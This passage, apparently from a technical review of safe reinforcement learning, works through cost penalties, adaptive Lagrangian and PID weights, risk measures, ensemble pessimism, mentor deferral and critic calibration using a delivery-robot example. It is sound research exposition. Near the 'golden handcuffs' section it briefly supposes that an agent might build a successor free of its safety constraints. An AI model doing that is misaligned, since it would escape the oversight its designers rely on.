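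A penalty of that size may describe the goal correctly, but the car can hardly learn from it. The variance of the return is roughly pr². With an accident probability p of one in a billion and a penalty r of ten billion, that is 10¹¹, and the car would need about 10¹³ manoeuvres to estimate its average return with a standard error of 0.1. Its first accident would come, on average, after a billion manoeuvres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that designers should enforce safety outside the learning process. In their system, a network learns "desires", such as a target speed and which cars to give way to, and a planner with fixed rules turns these into a path that keeps clear of other vehicles. The planner relies on predictions of where those vehicles will go, so it may fail to protect the car when the predictions are wrong. They describe their test, a difficult merge in a proprietary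 simulator, as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

Estimation error also undermines the claim that extra penalty does no harm. An exact critic outputs 0 on a route with no hazard, so a weight of 10,000 makes no difference, but a neural network seldom outputs exactly 0. If it outputs 0.001, the robot subtracts 10 from a trip that earns 1, and avoids a safe route. A heavy weight doesn't help with a missed hazard either. If the robot has never had a collision in the yard and estimates the risk there at 0, the weighted penalty is also 0. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for neural networks, in which the values of safe and unsafe states are no longer independent. They also expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because a very large one can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve.

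The premise that some policy never fails is false for most robots on real streets. Suppose that the long route carries a collision risk of 1 in 10,000, and that staying in the depot is worth −0.5 because parcels go undelivered. The robot takes the yard with a loss of 50, takes the long route with a loss of 200, and stays in the depot with a loss above 5,000. As the penalty grows, the deliveries count for less, until the robot compares its options on risk alone. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to do harm where failure is unavoidable, and suggest a limit on the risk instead. But a fixed penalty can't reliably enforce such a limit, for the same reason that no fixed weight made the robot split its trips between the two routes.

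The guarantee therefore holds only for a narrow class of problems, in which complete safety is possible and the agent can compute its values exactly. In other problems, a very large penalty mostly makes the agent avoid actions whose risk its critic overestimates.

### Agents that do worse than nothing

A robot that never leaves its depot never collides with anything, so a trained agent should at least do better than an idle one. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) lets researchers test this in a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns lie in the way but don't affect its reward. Side effects are the changes to the green cells, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

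Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from a company that makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, reports what happened when agents trained in SafeLife with a range of penalty weights. The article combines the results into a single score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

In the pattern-creation task, every trained agent scored below 0, which is the score for doing nothing for the full 1,000 steps. Some agents earned moderately high rewards and some caused few side effects, but no penalty weight produced an agent that did both.

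Pattern removal was easier, and the agents generally earned high positive scores. While the penalty weight was small, its exact value hardly mattered. Rewards fell quickly at a weight of about 0.35, but side effects dropped to nearly zero only at higher weights. In between, the agents earned low rewards and still caused many side effects, so a designer who raised the weight gradually would have found no good compromise. In a third task, where agents only had to reach an exit, heavier penalties reduced side effects but left them substantial. The agents did not reliably learn at any weight to walk through the yellow patterns, which repair themselves, instead of the green ones.

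The comparison with an idle agent depends on the score, which weights a unit of side effects 2.7 times as heavily as a unit of reward. With a lower weight, some of the pattern-creation agents might have scored higher than the idle agent. The abrupt change in pattern removal doesn't depend on the score, and it shows that tuning a penalty's weight can fail even when the designer tries many values. Idleness can also be harmful. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that a car trained to stay close to what would happen if it stopped acting might let go of the steering wheel.

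Changing how a penalty measures harm may help when changing its weight does not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) studies shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A slightly unsafe action and a very unsafe one can then lead to the same corrected action and the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the milder error. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction gives it one. The paper cites earlier experiments, including some on real quadrotors, in which such penalties often worked better than a constant penalty or none.

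### A weight that follows a budget

A company that has chosen a cost budget can let the training procedure find the weight. After each round of training, the procedure compares the average cost in that round, J, with the budget d, and changes the weight λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J − d))

where K is a step size. The weight rises when cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it. It stops at zero, because a negative weight would reward harm. The agent then adjusts its policy to earn as much reward as it can under the new weight, and the next round begins.

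*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compared an adaptive weight of this kind with fixed ones. Early in training, the adaptive controller followed demand closely but violated its temperature limits. As the weights rose, it learned to stay within the limits and follow demand when it could. It violated the limits less often, and by less, than controllers with either a small or a large fixed weight.

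The delivery robot shows how the rule can go wrong. It stops crossing the yard once the weight passes 99. Suppose the budget is 0.005, K is 1,000, and the weight starts at 50. While the robot crosses, its average cost is 0.01, so the weight rises by 1,000 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 5 a round. While it stays out, its cost is 0 and the weight falls by 5 a round. A robot that responded at once would keep the weight close to 99.

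In practice a policy changes gradually. Suppose the robot's behaviour lags ten rounds behind the weight. The weight passes 99 after ten rounds, but the robot keeps crossing for ten more, until the weight is 150. It then stops crossing and starts again ten rounds after the weight has dropped below 99, when the weight is 45. From then on, the robot alternates between 21 rounds of crossing on every trip and 21 rounds of never crossing. Its average cost over a full cycle is 0.005, exactly the budget, even though its cost is double the budget for half the cycle and it earns nothing for the other half.

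Stooke and colleagues explain these swings with control theory. The weight is a running sum of past excesses over the budget, which engineers call integral control. The sum grows as long as cost is above the budget, even if cost is falling fast, so it peaks just as cost returns to the budget, when the agent no longer needs so much discouragement. They build on 1988 work by Platt and Barr, who found that the equations for the solution and the weight together describe an oscillator, like a mass on a spring. Proofs that the method eventually finds a good policy don't remove the problem, since they rely on a weight that changes more slowly than the policy. With such a slow weight, an agent may break its budget for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

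Their remedy is to calculate the weight from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K₁E + K₂S + K₃U)

E is the current excess over the budget, S is the running sum of excesses, and U is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if cost fell. Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. Suppose the robot has a budget of 5 collisions per 1,000 trips, and S is 10 after a round with 8 collisions. In the next round it has 12 collisions, so E = 7, S = 17 and U = 4. If K₁, K₂ and K₃ are 2, 1 and 3, the weight is 2 × 7 + 1 × 17 + 3 × 4 = 43. If the robot then has only 4 collisions, E is −1, S is 16 and U is 0, so the weight drops to 14. A weight based on S alone would have dropped only from 17 to 16.

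Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots perform tasks among hazards. With the traditional rule, cost overshot the limit or oscillated in most environments. A larger step size made the swings smaller and faster but eventually reduced the reward, because noise made the weight jump between extremes. Adding the term for the current excess damped the swings and kept rewards high over a wide range of step sizes. It also reduced total violations during training in all four tasks where they made the full comparison, with four runs at each setting. The term for rising cost removed the remaining overshoot in a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons.

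To deal with the problem of units, they also rescaled cost so that, at a weight of 1, reward and cost influence each policy update equally. Multiplying or dividing all rewards by ten then hardly changed the course of training.

The controller makes the weight easier to manage, but someone still has to tune the controller. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, warns that the weight oscillates if the controller's multipliers are too large and responds too slowly if they are too small. A high starting weight makes early exploration safer but may keep the agent from doing its task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that includes the traditional rule and the PID version as special cases, and reports better results in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement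 Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem even for methods with a single weight.

An adaptive weight can also fail to hold the budget at all. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested the traditional rule, with a budget of 0.01, on agents that choose how long a control system should wait before its next action. On a pendulum task, the rate of serious violations was about 8% for the best saved version of the agent and 43% for the final one, with a spread of 49 points across training runs. On a simulated quadrotor, the rates were 35% and 59%. A competing method that overrode unsafe actions had no such violations, by design, and also acted less often on both tasks.

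### What quiet periods do to the weight

The adaptive rule responds to recorded harm, which can differ greatly from the underlying risk when harm is rare. Suppose the robot crosses the yard on every trip and updates its weight after every 100 trips, again with K = 1,000 and a budget of 0.005. The true risk of 1% is twice the budget, so the weight should rise. But the robot has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of completing 100 trips without a collision. After such a round the weight falls by 5, even though the yard is just as busy. A round with one collision, which is about equally likely, raises the weight by 5, and a round with two raises it by 15.

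On average the weight still rises by 5 a round, so at this level of risk a lucky run only delays the correction. When harm is rarer, the weight changes more unevenly. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a budget of half that, about 99 rounds in 100 pass without a collision, and the weight falls slightly after each one. A single collision raises it by 199 times as much as a quiet round lowers it. The weight therefore tends to be lowest just before a collision and highest just after, even though the risk stays the same.

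A robot that avoids the yard also records no collisions there, so the penalty's weight falls until the robot goes back in. This is partly intended, because an unused budget allows the robot to take some risk. But the recorded cost is 0 whether the yard has become safe, the robot has been lucky or the robot has stayed away, so the update is the same in each case. Only the critic can store the information that the yard is still dangerous, and it may lose that information too if it trains only on recent trips.

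Longer rounds reduce the effect of luck. With 1,000 trips per round, only about one round in 23,000 would be clean. But the weight would change a tenth as often, and slow responses cause the large swings. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per trip, a round would need about 46,000 trips to reduce the chance of a clean round to 1%.

Another option is to make the update deliberately pessimistic. Earlier theory allowed the total violation of the budget to grow with the square root of the number of episodes. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that a pessimistic update can keep the total bounded with high probability if a strictly safe policy exists. If the agent knows such a policy from the start, a related method can avoid violations altogether. A violation here means that expected cost exceeds the budget, so a robot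 that never violates the budget can still hit a cart.

Quiet periods matter most when the weight keeps changing after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) proposes A-Lag, a method that keeps adjusting the weight as an agent adapts to a new task without retraining. A-Lag multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where λ is the weight and ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost on a standardised scale, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a weight of 2 reduces the probability of the costly one from 50% to 12%. After each episode, the weight rises if the agent exceeded its budget and falls if it stayed under.

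In five simulated environments with hidden hazards or speed limits, A-Lag had a lower average cost than the same kind of agent without the adjustment, but a lower final return in four of them. Kwon and colleagues prove that, given the same history, a higher weight never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. They don't claim that the agent will meet its budget, because the prediction covers only one step and different actions lead to different situations later. The weight also starts at zero in every new deployment. If the delivery robot used this method and crossed a yard 100 times per episode, the weight would still be zero after the first episode in 37% of deployments.

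## When uncertainty should add to a penalty

In a single choice with fixed gains and losses, a robot that is guessing at a collision risk of 1% has no reason to subtract a larger penalty than one that has learned the same figure from ten thousand trips, though many designers would want it to.

The shortcut is worth 1 − 51p, which is linear in p, so its expected value depends only on the average of p. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the yard is completely safe and a 10% chance that its risk is 10%. The average risk is then 1%. A trip is worth 1 in the first case and −4.10 in the second, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4.10 = 0.49. The expected value is the same for a robot that knows the risk is exactly 1%.

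In a comment on michaelcohen's post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, gives the example of an earlier technique that leaves an agent unsure whether an unfamiliar lava tile is good or bad. The tile's expected reward is still 0, so the agent has no reason to walk around it unless its planning is also risk-averse.

Lack of data can still keep a robot out of the yard by raising its mean estimate of the risk. If a new robot starts out treating every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its mean estimate after n clean trips is 1/(n + 2). After 20 trips that is 4.5%, above the break-even risk of 1/51 (about 2%), so on a single choice the robot should go the long way round. After 50 trips it is 1/52, just below break-even. Because the mean already reflects the lack of data, adding a further margin for it would count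 the same ignorance twice.

### What can justify an addition

The argument fails if losses grow faster than the number of collisions. Suppose a company's loss over every hundred trips is 40 times the square of the number of collisions, because a third collision brings an inspection as well as a repair bill. One collision then costs 40, two cost 160 and three cost 360. If the risk is known to be 1%, the loss averages 79.6, and the 99 clean trips leave a profit of 19.4. If the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the average number of collisions is still one, but the loss averages 119.2 and the company loses 20.2 overall on average. Ideally the designer would include the rising loss in the cost assigned to collisions, but adding to the penalty for uncertainty is a rough substitute.

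Repeated use of one estimate can cause such losses. Over 10,000 trips at a known risk of 1%, a fleet's total loss averages 4,900 and typically varies by about 500 in either direction through luck. If there is instead a 10% chance that the risk is 10% on every trip, the average is still 4,900, but the fleet has a 10% chance of losing about 41,000. A company that goes bankrupt at a loss of 20,000 can ignore the variation from luck, but it has to account for the chance that its estimate is too low on every trip.

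Irreversible harm increases the loss itself. If a collision destroys the robot, the loss includes everything the robot would have earned afterwards. Once the designer has counted that, expected value accounts for it correctly. Irreversible harm also stops the robot from using what it has just learned, which matters when deciding whether to experiment.

The most troublesome reason to raise a penalty under uncertainty is that the robot's model may be wrong. The calculation above takes the robot's beliefs as given. If its model of the yard leaves out forklifts, the 1% is an average over the wrong possibilities. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the economists' term "Knightian uncertainty" for ignorance about situations the agent has no learned model of.

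The agent in michaelcohen's post, designed with Marcus Hutter, responds by planning for the worst model it still finds plausible. It collects its most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level β, and values each plan by the worst result under any of them. Suppose the robot gives a 60% probability to a risk of 0.5%, 30% to a risk of 1.5% and 10% to a risk of 4%. An ordinary robot would plan for the mean, 1.15%, and cross. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic robot considers only the first two models, plans for 1.5% and also crosses. With β at 0.95, it must include the third, so it plans for 4% and stays out. The robot can't learn the right β from its data, and michaelcohen writes that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe.

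### Uncertainty as a reason to try

A trip also gives the robot information, which the analysis so far has left out by weighing the trip's downsides only against the delivery. The less the robot knows, the more that information may be worth.

Suppose the yard's risk is equally likely to be 0 or 5%. The mean is 2.5%, which is above the break-even risk, so a single trip is worth −0.275 on average. A robot with 10,000 trips ahead of it should still enter and stop after the first collision, since a collision proves that the risk is 5%. If the yard is safe, the robot earns 10,000. If not, it completes an average of 19 clean trips and then loses 50 in the collision, for an average net loss of 31. This plan earns nearly 5,000 on average, compared with 0 for staying out. If the risk were known to be 2.5%, the robot should stay out, because it would learn nothing from its trips that could change its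 decision.

Adding to the penalty because of uncertainty is counterproductive here, because it most discourages the trials that would teach the agent the most. But the plan is worthwhile only if the harm from a collision is below about 10,000, so it is suitable when a collision would dent a crate but not when it would injure a child. The case for adding to the penalty is therefore strongest when a single failure would do more harm than all later trips could make up for, or when the agent can't gather more data anyway.

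### Penalising the bad tail

Designers who want to penalise uncertainty must decide whether they mean chance or ignorance, because the methods differ. For chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, a common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. In 10,000 trips at a 1% risk, the worst 500 consist of 100 collisions and 400 clean trips, so the worst 5% average

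(400 × 1 − 100 × 50)/500 = −9.2

although the mean trip gains 0.49. A robot that maximised this figure would take the long route.

For a cost C and a level β, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, define

CVaR_β(C) = E[C | C ≥ VaR_β(C)]

where VaR_β(C), the value at risk, is the smallest figure that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β. A level of 0.95 picks out the worst 5%. The formula works for costs that vary smoothly. In the yard, 99% of trips tie at the cut-off, so a programmer who applied it literally would average every trip and get the ordinary mean. The calculation above avoids this by counting only enough of the tied trips to make up 5%.

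With a single possible loss and p below 5%, the tail measure only multiplies the robot's risk estimate by 20. The worst 5% of trips average 1 − 51p/0.05, or 1 − 1,020p, so the break-even risk falls to about 0.1%. Once p reaches 5%, the tail consists entirely of collisions and the average stays at −50, so the measure no longer distinguishes a 5% risk from a 50% risk.

The measure is more useful when harms differ in size. If a scratch has a penalty of 1 and happens on half of all trips, the average penalty is 0.5 a trip. A crash with a penalty of 50 that happens on one trip in a hundred has the same average. Over the worst 5% of trips, however, the average penalty is 1 for the scratch and 10 for the crash. A company that makes thousands of trips will nearly always do better by minimizing the average penalty over all trips, unless one very bad trip can end the business.

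Enwerem and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach goals among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas, with a term in the training loss for the CVaR of its violations. In 100 test episodes it reached 448 goals, compared with 329 for a version with a term for the mean cost and 239 for a version with neither term. The average violation costs were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05, respectively. The CVaR version reached many more goals at about the same violation cost, which is useful but isn't evidence that the robot became safer. CVaR levels of 0.9 and 0.95 gave identical scores, so the test also doesn't show what a stronger aversion to the worst outcomes would do.

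### Penalising disagreement

For ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, a designer can train several cost critics on the same records, each from different starting values. The critics tend to agree where there is plenty of data and to diverge where there is little. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, replace the single predicted cost with an upper bound:

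mean of the critics + k × their standard deviation

where k is a number that the designer chooses. Suppose the robot's critics average 1% with a spread of 0.6 percentage points, and k is 2. The robot then acts on an estimate of 2.2%, values the shortcut at −0.12 and refuses. With a spread of 0.3 points the estimate is 1.6%, the shortcut is worth 0.18, and the robot goes.

This penalty, unlike a tail penalty, shrinks as records accumulate. If the robot estimated risk by counting collisions, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points after about 275 trips and 0.3 after about 1,100. If k is 2 and the mean is 1%, the robot starts to cross when the standard error falls below 0.48 points, after roughly 430 trips. Someone else has to supply those trips, because a robot that stays out of the yard gathers no records there.

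Whether the robot refuses depends as much on k as on the data. With a spread of 0.6 points, it refuses for any k above 1.6, and with a spread of 0.3 points, for any k above 3.2. The spread also measures only how much the critics disagree. If they were all trained on the same records, and none of those records includes a forklift, their estimates can be close to each other and still be wrong.

Guo and colleagues study offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of records and can't try anything new during training. An upper bound on the penalty suits this setting because the agent can't gain information by exploring. Guo and colleagues add that a critic's errors tend to make penalties look too low once the agent searches for actions with low penalties, and they accept that the bound rules out some acceptable policies.

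Guo and colleagues compared seven methods on four simulated running tasks, and theirs was the only one to stay within the cost budget on all of them. One rival, CPQ, assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. It incurred no cost on the task with a four-legged runner but earned far less reward than the worst run in its training records, and on another task its cost was nearly fifteen times the budget. On a third task, a method with an ordinary adaptive weight had a higher reward and a lower cost than the new method. Guo and colleagues changed several things at once and report no test that varied k, so we can't tell from the results how much of the safety came from the upper bound.

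The same idea applies to rewards, except that uncertainty is subtracted. A common way to improve a language model's answers is to generate many, score them with a learned reward model and return the best. With more candidates, the highest score is more likely to result from an error in the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explores a remedy based on lower confidence bounds, which reduce an answer's score when that score is uncertain.

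### Caution that nobody specified

An agent can also use an ensemble to work out which action is cautious. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, first released in 2021, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could discover this without being given a list of safe states or actions.

The k-of-N method starts with a large set of neural networks that have learned the reward function from the same familiar examples. In each round, it draws N networks at random, scores the current policy under each, and adjusts the policy to do better under the k networks that score it worst. The agent optimises the average when k equals N, and prepares for nearly the worst case when k is 1 and N is large. As N grows, the result approaches CVaR, calculated over the worst models instead of the worst trips. Suppose a robot draws five models, which estimate the yard's risk at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%,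 1.3% and 2%. It crosses if it averages all five estimates (1%) or the highest two (1.65%), but stays out if it uses only the highest.

In the first task, the agent earned 1 for labelling a handwritten digit correctly and 0 for labelling it wrongly. An eleventh action, equivalent to asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training only on digits, the agent was shown pictures of clothing and letters. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing. With 1-of-20, the most cautious setting, the agent asked for help on 29% of the clothing when the method prepared one policy for all the pictures together, and 89% when it prepared a separate policy for each picture. The second arrangement uses the worst networks for each picture, so pessimism about one picture isn't averaged away across the others. The same agent asked for help on 68% of letters, and those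 it labelled anyway were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o, s and l. It asked for help on at most 2% of ordinary digits, so its caution had little effect on the kind of picture it was trained on.

The second task had no plainly cautious action. Naming a digit a correctly earned a + 1, while naming it wrongly lost (a + 2)/9, so higher labels meant both larger gains and larger losses. When shown clothing, the robust agents shifted towards low labels. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has an expected reward of exactly −0.1 for every label, so a wholly ignorant agent that cared only about average reward would have no preference. The robust agents chose low stakes because they were averse to bad models, not because low labels raised their expected reward. In a third task, asking for help earned a small reward when a signal showed that help was available and a large penalty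 otherwise. When shown clothing, the robust agents asked for help when it was available and almost never when it wasn't.

The last task was a small driving simulation in which the car received a reward of 1 for each space it moved forward and a penalty of twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they later appeared on the road, agents that used the average of the networks almost always drove at full speed, because the clearest pattern in training was that driving fast on the road earned more reward. The robust agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalized the collision penalty from the ditches to the road, and k-of-N gave weight to those networks.

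These results show that caution can come from general learning methods, at least in small environments, but that these methods need enough training data. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, more robust settings no longer produced more requests for help. The networks had too little data to consistently predict the steady 0.25 reward for asking for help, so no action stood out as dependable. An agent of this kind may thus fail to be cautious when it has learned the least. With 10% of the digits, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set.

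The method covers uncertainty about rewards only. It assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world, and it must evaluate each policy exactly. In the yard, most of the uncertainty is about where the carts will go, which the method assumes is known.

### Asking instead of refusing

With a larger penalty, the robot can still only cross the yard or avoid it. If a dispatcher can see the yard through a camera, the robot can also call and ask whether it is busy. Suppose that on each trip the yard is equally likely to be empty, with no risk, or busy, with a risk of 5%. The robot can't tell which, so it estimates a mean risk of 2.5% and takes the long route every time. With the dispatcher's answer, it would cross on half the trips and earn an average reward of 0.50, so calling is worthwhile if each call reduces the reward by less than that. If the risk were 2.5% on every trip, a call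 would gain nothing. Calling helps when the dispatcher knows something the robot doesn't, and a larger penalty makes no use of that knowledge.

Ebtekar and Cohen build an agent around this option. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose, which explains the name "golden handcuffs". The agent chooses actions by ordinary expected value, and its pessimism comes entirely from its beliefs about what might happen. Uncertainty therefore affects its choices by changing the mean, as it did for the robot with 20 clean trips.

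At each step the agent estimates the value of its best plan. If the estimate is −1 or lower, one of a set of trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs, acts instead. If the agent assigns probability q to a future in which every reward is −L, its best plan is worth at most 1 − (L + 1)q. When L is 999, a mentor therefore takes over if q is 0.2% or higher. The agent also hands over control at random, for longer stretches, to learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried.

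Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps, and that the share of steps spent in random handovers falls toward zero. The decline is slow under the theorem's schedule, in which a handover starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

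The safety theorem concerns events that a short computer program can recognise, such as "the robot has driven through the fence". If L is large enough, the agent's own policy never takes an action that completes such an event until a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with every extra bit of program length, so ten more bits require an L about a thousand times larger. The bound on the number of steps at which the agent defers to a mentor under the low-value rule grows in proportion to L. The agent may therefore have to defer much more to protect against more complicated disasters.

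The proofs assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers and that it never gives a negative reward. They also require an agent that no computer can run, since it weighs every computable environment, and the paper reports no experiments. The rule doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the robot may never use a harmless lane if no dispatcher has used it. The mentors have to be safe in any situation the agent hands to them, and the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. The paper's most useful idea for design is probably that the agent can hand over control when its own estimate of value collapses, without a separate detector for danger.

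### Abstaining without a mentor

A robot may have nobody to ask for help. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can only commit, by following a policy it already has, or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, and the agent learns nothing from it. Committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. Without some assumption, an agent that faces one unboundedly good action and one unboundedly bad one can only guess which is which. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy works in the most familiar situation and that its reward changes by no more than a fixed amount for each unit of distance from that situation.

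Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, but the paper first shows that such indiscriminate trials can be ruinous. An agent that always commits on the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough that their average distance is infinite.

Caution can't solve every case. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 rounds, all in situations 1,000 units from the familiar one, and committing either always earns 1 or always loses 999. The agent can find out which only by committing. If it never commits, it may miss out on a total of 1,000, and if it commits once, it may lose 999. No algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero in cases like this.

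Between these extremes their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Outside, the agent always abstains. Inside, it divides the region into small cells and keeps committing in each one until the evidence certifies harm, which happens when

average reward so far + margin for luck + margin for differences within the cell < 0

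If a cell has averaged −0.6, with a margin of 0.8 for luck and a second margin of 0.1, the sum is 0.3 and the agent commits again. After four times as many trials, the margin for luck halves to 0.4. If the average hasn't changed, the sum is now −0.1 and the agent gives up on the cell for good. Uncertainty therefore makes the agent more willing to act inside the region, where it can recover from a mistake, and less willing to act outside it, where it might not. A robot following this rule would keep crossing the familiar yard after a first collision, but would stay out on the first day of snow.

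Liaw and Plaut prove that the average shortfall per round goes to zero when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. The speed depends on how many features describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of the bound that covers the trusted region allows a shortfall of 1% of a million rounds with one feature and 32% with ten. A delivery robot's cameras supply thousands of features. The proof also assumes that rewards change smoothly between situations and that the agent knows in advance how quickly they can change. A kerb breaks the smoothness assumption because only a few centimetres separate the pavement from the traffic.

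Liaw and Plaut also point out that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable. A loss of 10,000 is catastrophic over 10,000 rounds but minor over a billion, so the trusted region grows with the number of rounds. That is reasonable for money, but harms that call for a hard rule still need a separate limit that doesn't loosen as the robot's working life lengthens.

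## What it means for a learned penalty to be calibrated

The robot uses its critic's numbers to decide whether to cross the yard, ask the dispatcher or stay away. Those numbers can match the probabilities of harm, match the expected costs, rank actions correctly from safest to most dangerous, or lead to the correct choice at the break-even risk. A critic can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

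Suppose the robot serves three yards, A, B and C, equally often, with true collision risks of 0.5%, 1% and 4% respectively. The break-even risk is 1.96%, so the robot should cross A and B and take the longer route around C.

| Critic | Yard A (0.5%) | Yard B (1%) | Yard C (4%) | Calibrated | Order right | Routes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 5% | 10% | 40% | No | Yes | No, avoids all three |
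| Scrambled | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3% | No | No | Yes |
| Flat | 1.83% | 1.83% | 1.83% | Yes | No | No, crosses all three |

The flat critic is calibrated because 1.83% of the trips to which it assigns a 1.83% chance of collision end in one, but it sends the robot through yard C at a net loss. The scrambled critic gets every probability wrong but still picks the right route at each yard. It would pick the wrong yard if the robot had to choose between A and B.

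Expected cost can be wrong even when the probability is right. If the carts in yard A travel in trains, so that each collision does five units of damage, the expected cost is 0.025 per trip and the correct penalty is 1.25, which is more than the reward for a trip. A robot that correctly estimates the risk at 0.5% but counts each collision as one unit subtracts only 0.25, so it crosses. A critic that predicted a 2.5% chance of one unit of damage would give the correct penalty even though its probability is wrong.

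Even a correct probability of failure isn't enough to decide whether to intervene. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies a critic that monitors a language-model agent and, by default, intervenes when it estimates the chance of failure to be above 60%. It either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning. Intervening is worthwhile only if it makes the agent less likely to fail, which the critic's prediction doesn't measure.

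### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

Suppose engineers test a critic's probabilities by sending the robot on 1,000 trips, regardless of the critic's predictions, and grouping the trips by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Trips | Collisions | Observed rate | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 1% | 5.94 |
| 1.5% | 300 | 12 | 4% | 11.71 |
| 10% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 5.00 |
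| All trips | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% | 22.65 |

A reliability diagram plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis, so a calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 1% group is on the diagonal, the 1.5% group is above it because collisions were more common than predicted, and the 10% group is below it because they were less common than predicted.

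The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, where a collision counts as 1 and a clean trip as 0. Lower scores are better. In the 10% group, each collision adds 0.9² = 0.81 and each clean trip adds 0.1² = 0.01, so the group's total is 5 × 0.81 + 95 × 0.01 = 5.00. The total over all 1,000 trips is 22.65, so the score is 22.65/1,000 = 0.02265.

That number is hard to interpret when harm is rare. A critic that always predicted zero risk would score 0.02300, almost as well. One that predicted 2.3% for every trip would score 0.02247 and beat the critic in the table. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), a paper on critics for language-model agents, splits the score into the squared error of the predicted probabilities and the uncertainty of the outcomes. If the observed rates in the table are the true risks, the squared error is only 0.00044. The remaining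 0.02221, about 98% of the score, would then come from chance, which no critic could remove.

The score also doesn't rank errors by how much they affect the robot. The error in the 10% group adds more to the score than the error in the 1.5% group, but the robot should avoid the trips in the 10% group whether their risk is 5% or 10%. The error in the 1.5% group sends the robot on 300 trips that lose an average of 1.04 each.

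Another common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of trips. Here it is 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.25 percentage points. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) uses the usual version, with ten bins of equal width. These bins are too coarse for rare harm, because the first runs from 0 to 10% and the robot's decision depends only on whether a trip's predicted risk is above or below 1.96%.

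### How balanced batches distort the scale

A critic overstates how often harm occurs if it trains on a much higher proportion of dangerous states than the agent encounters, as the fear model of Lipton and colleagues does. The size of the overstatement can be estimated by comparing the odds of a dangerous state in the training data with the odds the agent faces.

Suppose that harm follows 1% of the states in the robot's experience, and that these states make up half of every training batch. Sampling has then multiplied the share of harmful records by 50, from 1% to 50%, and the share of harmless records by 50/99, from 99% to 50%. In any given situation, the ratio of harmful to harmless records is therefore 50 ÷ (50/99) = 99 times what it was. This ratio is the odds of harm, which equal p/(1 − p) when harm has probability p. For a state with a true risk of 1%, sampling raises the odds from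 1/99 to 1, so a critic that fits its training data perfectly estimates the risk at 50%.

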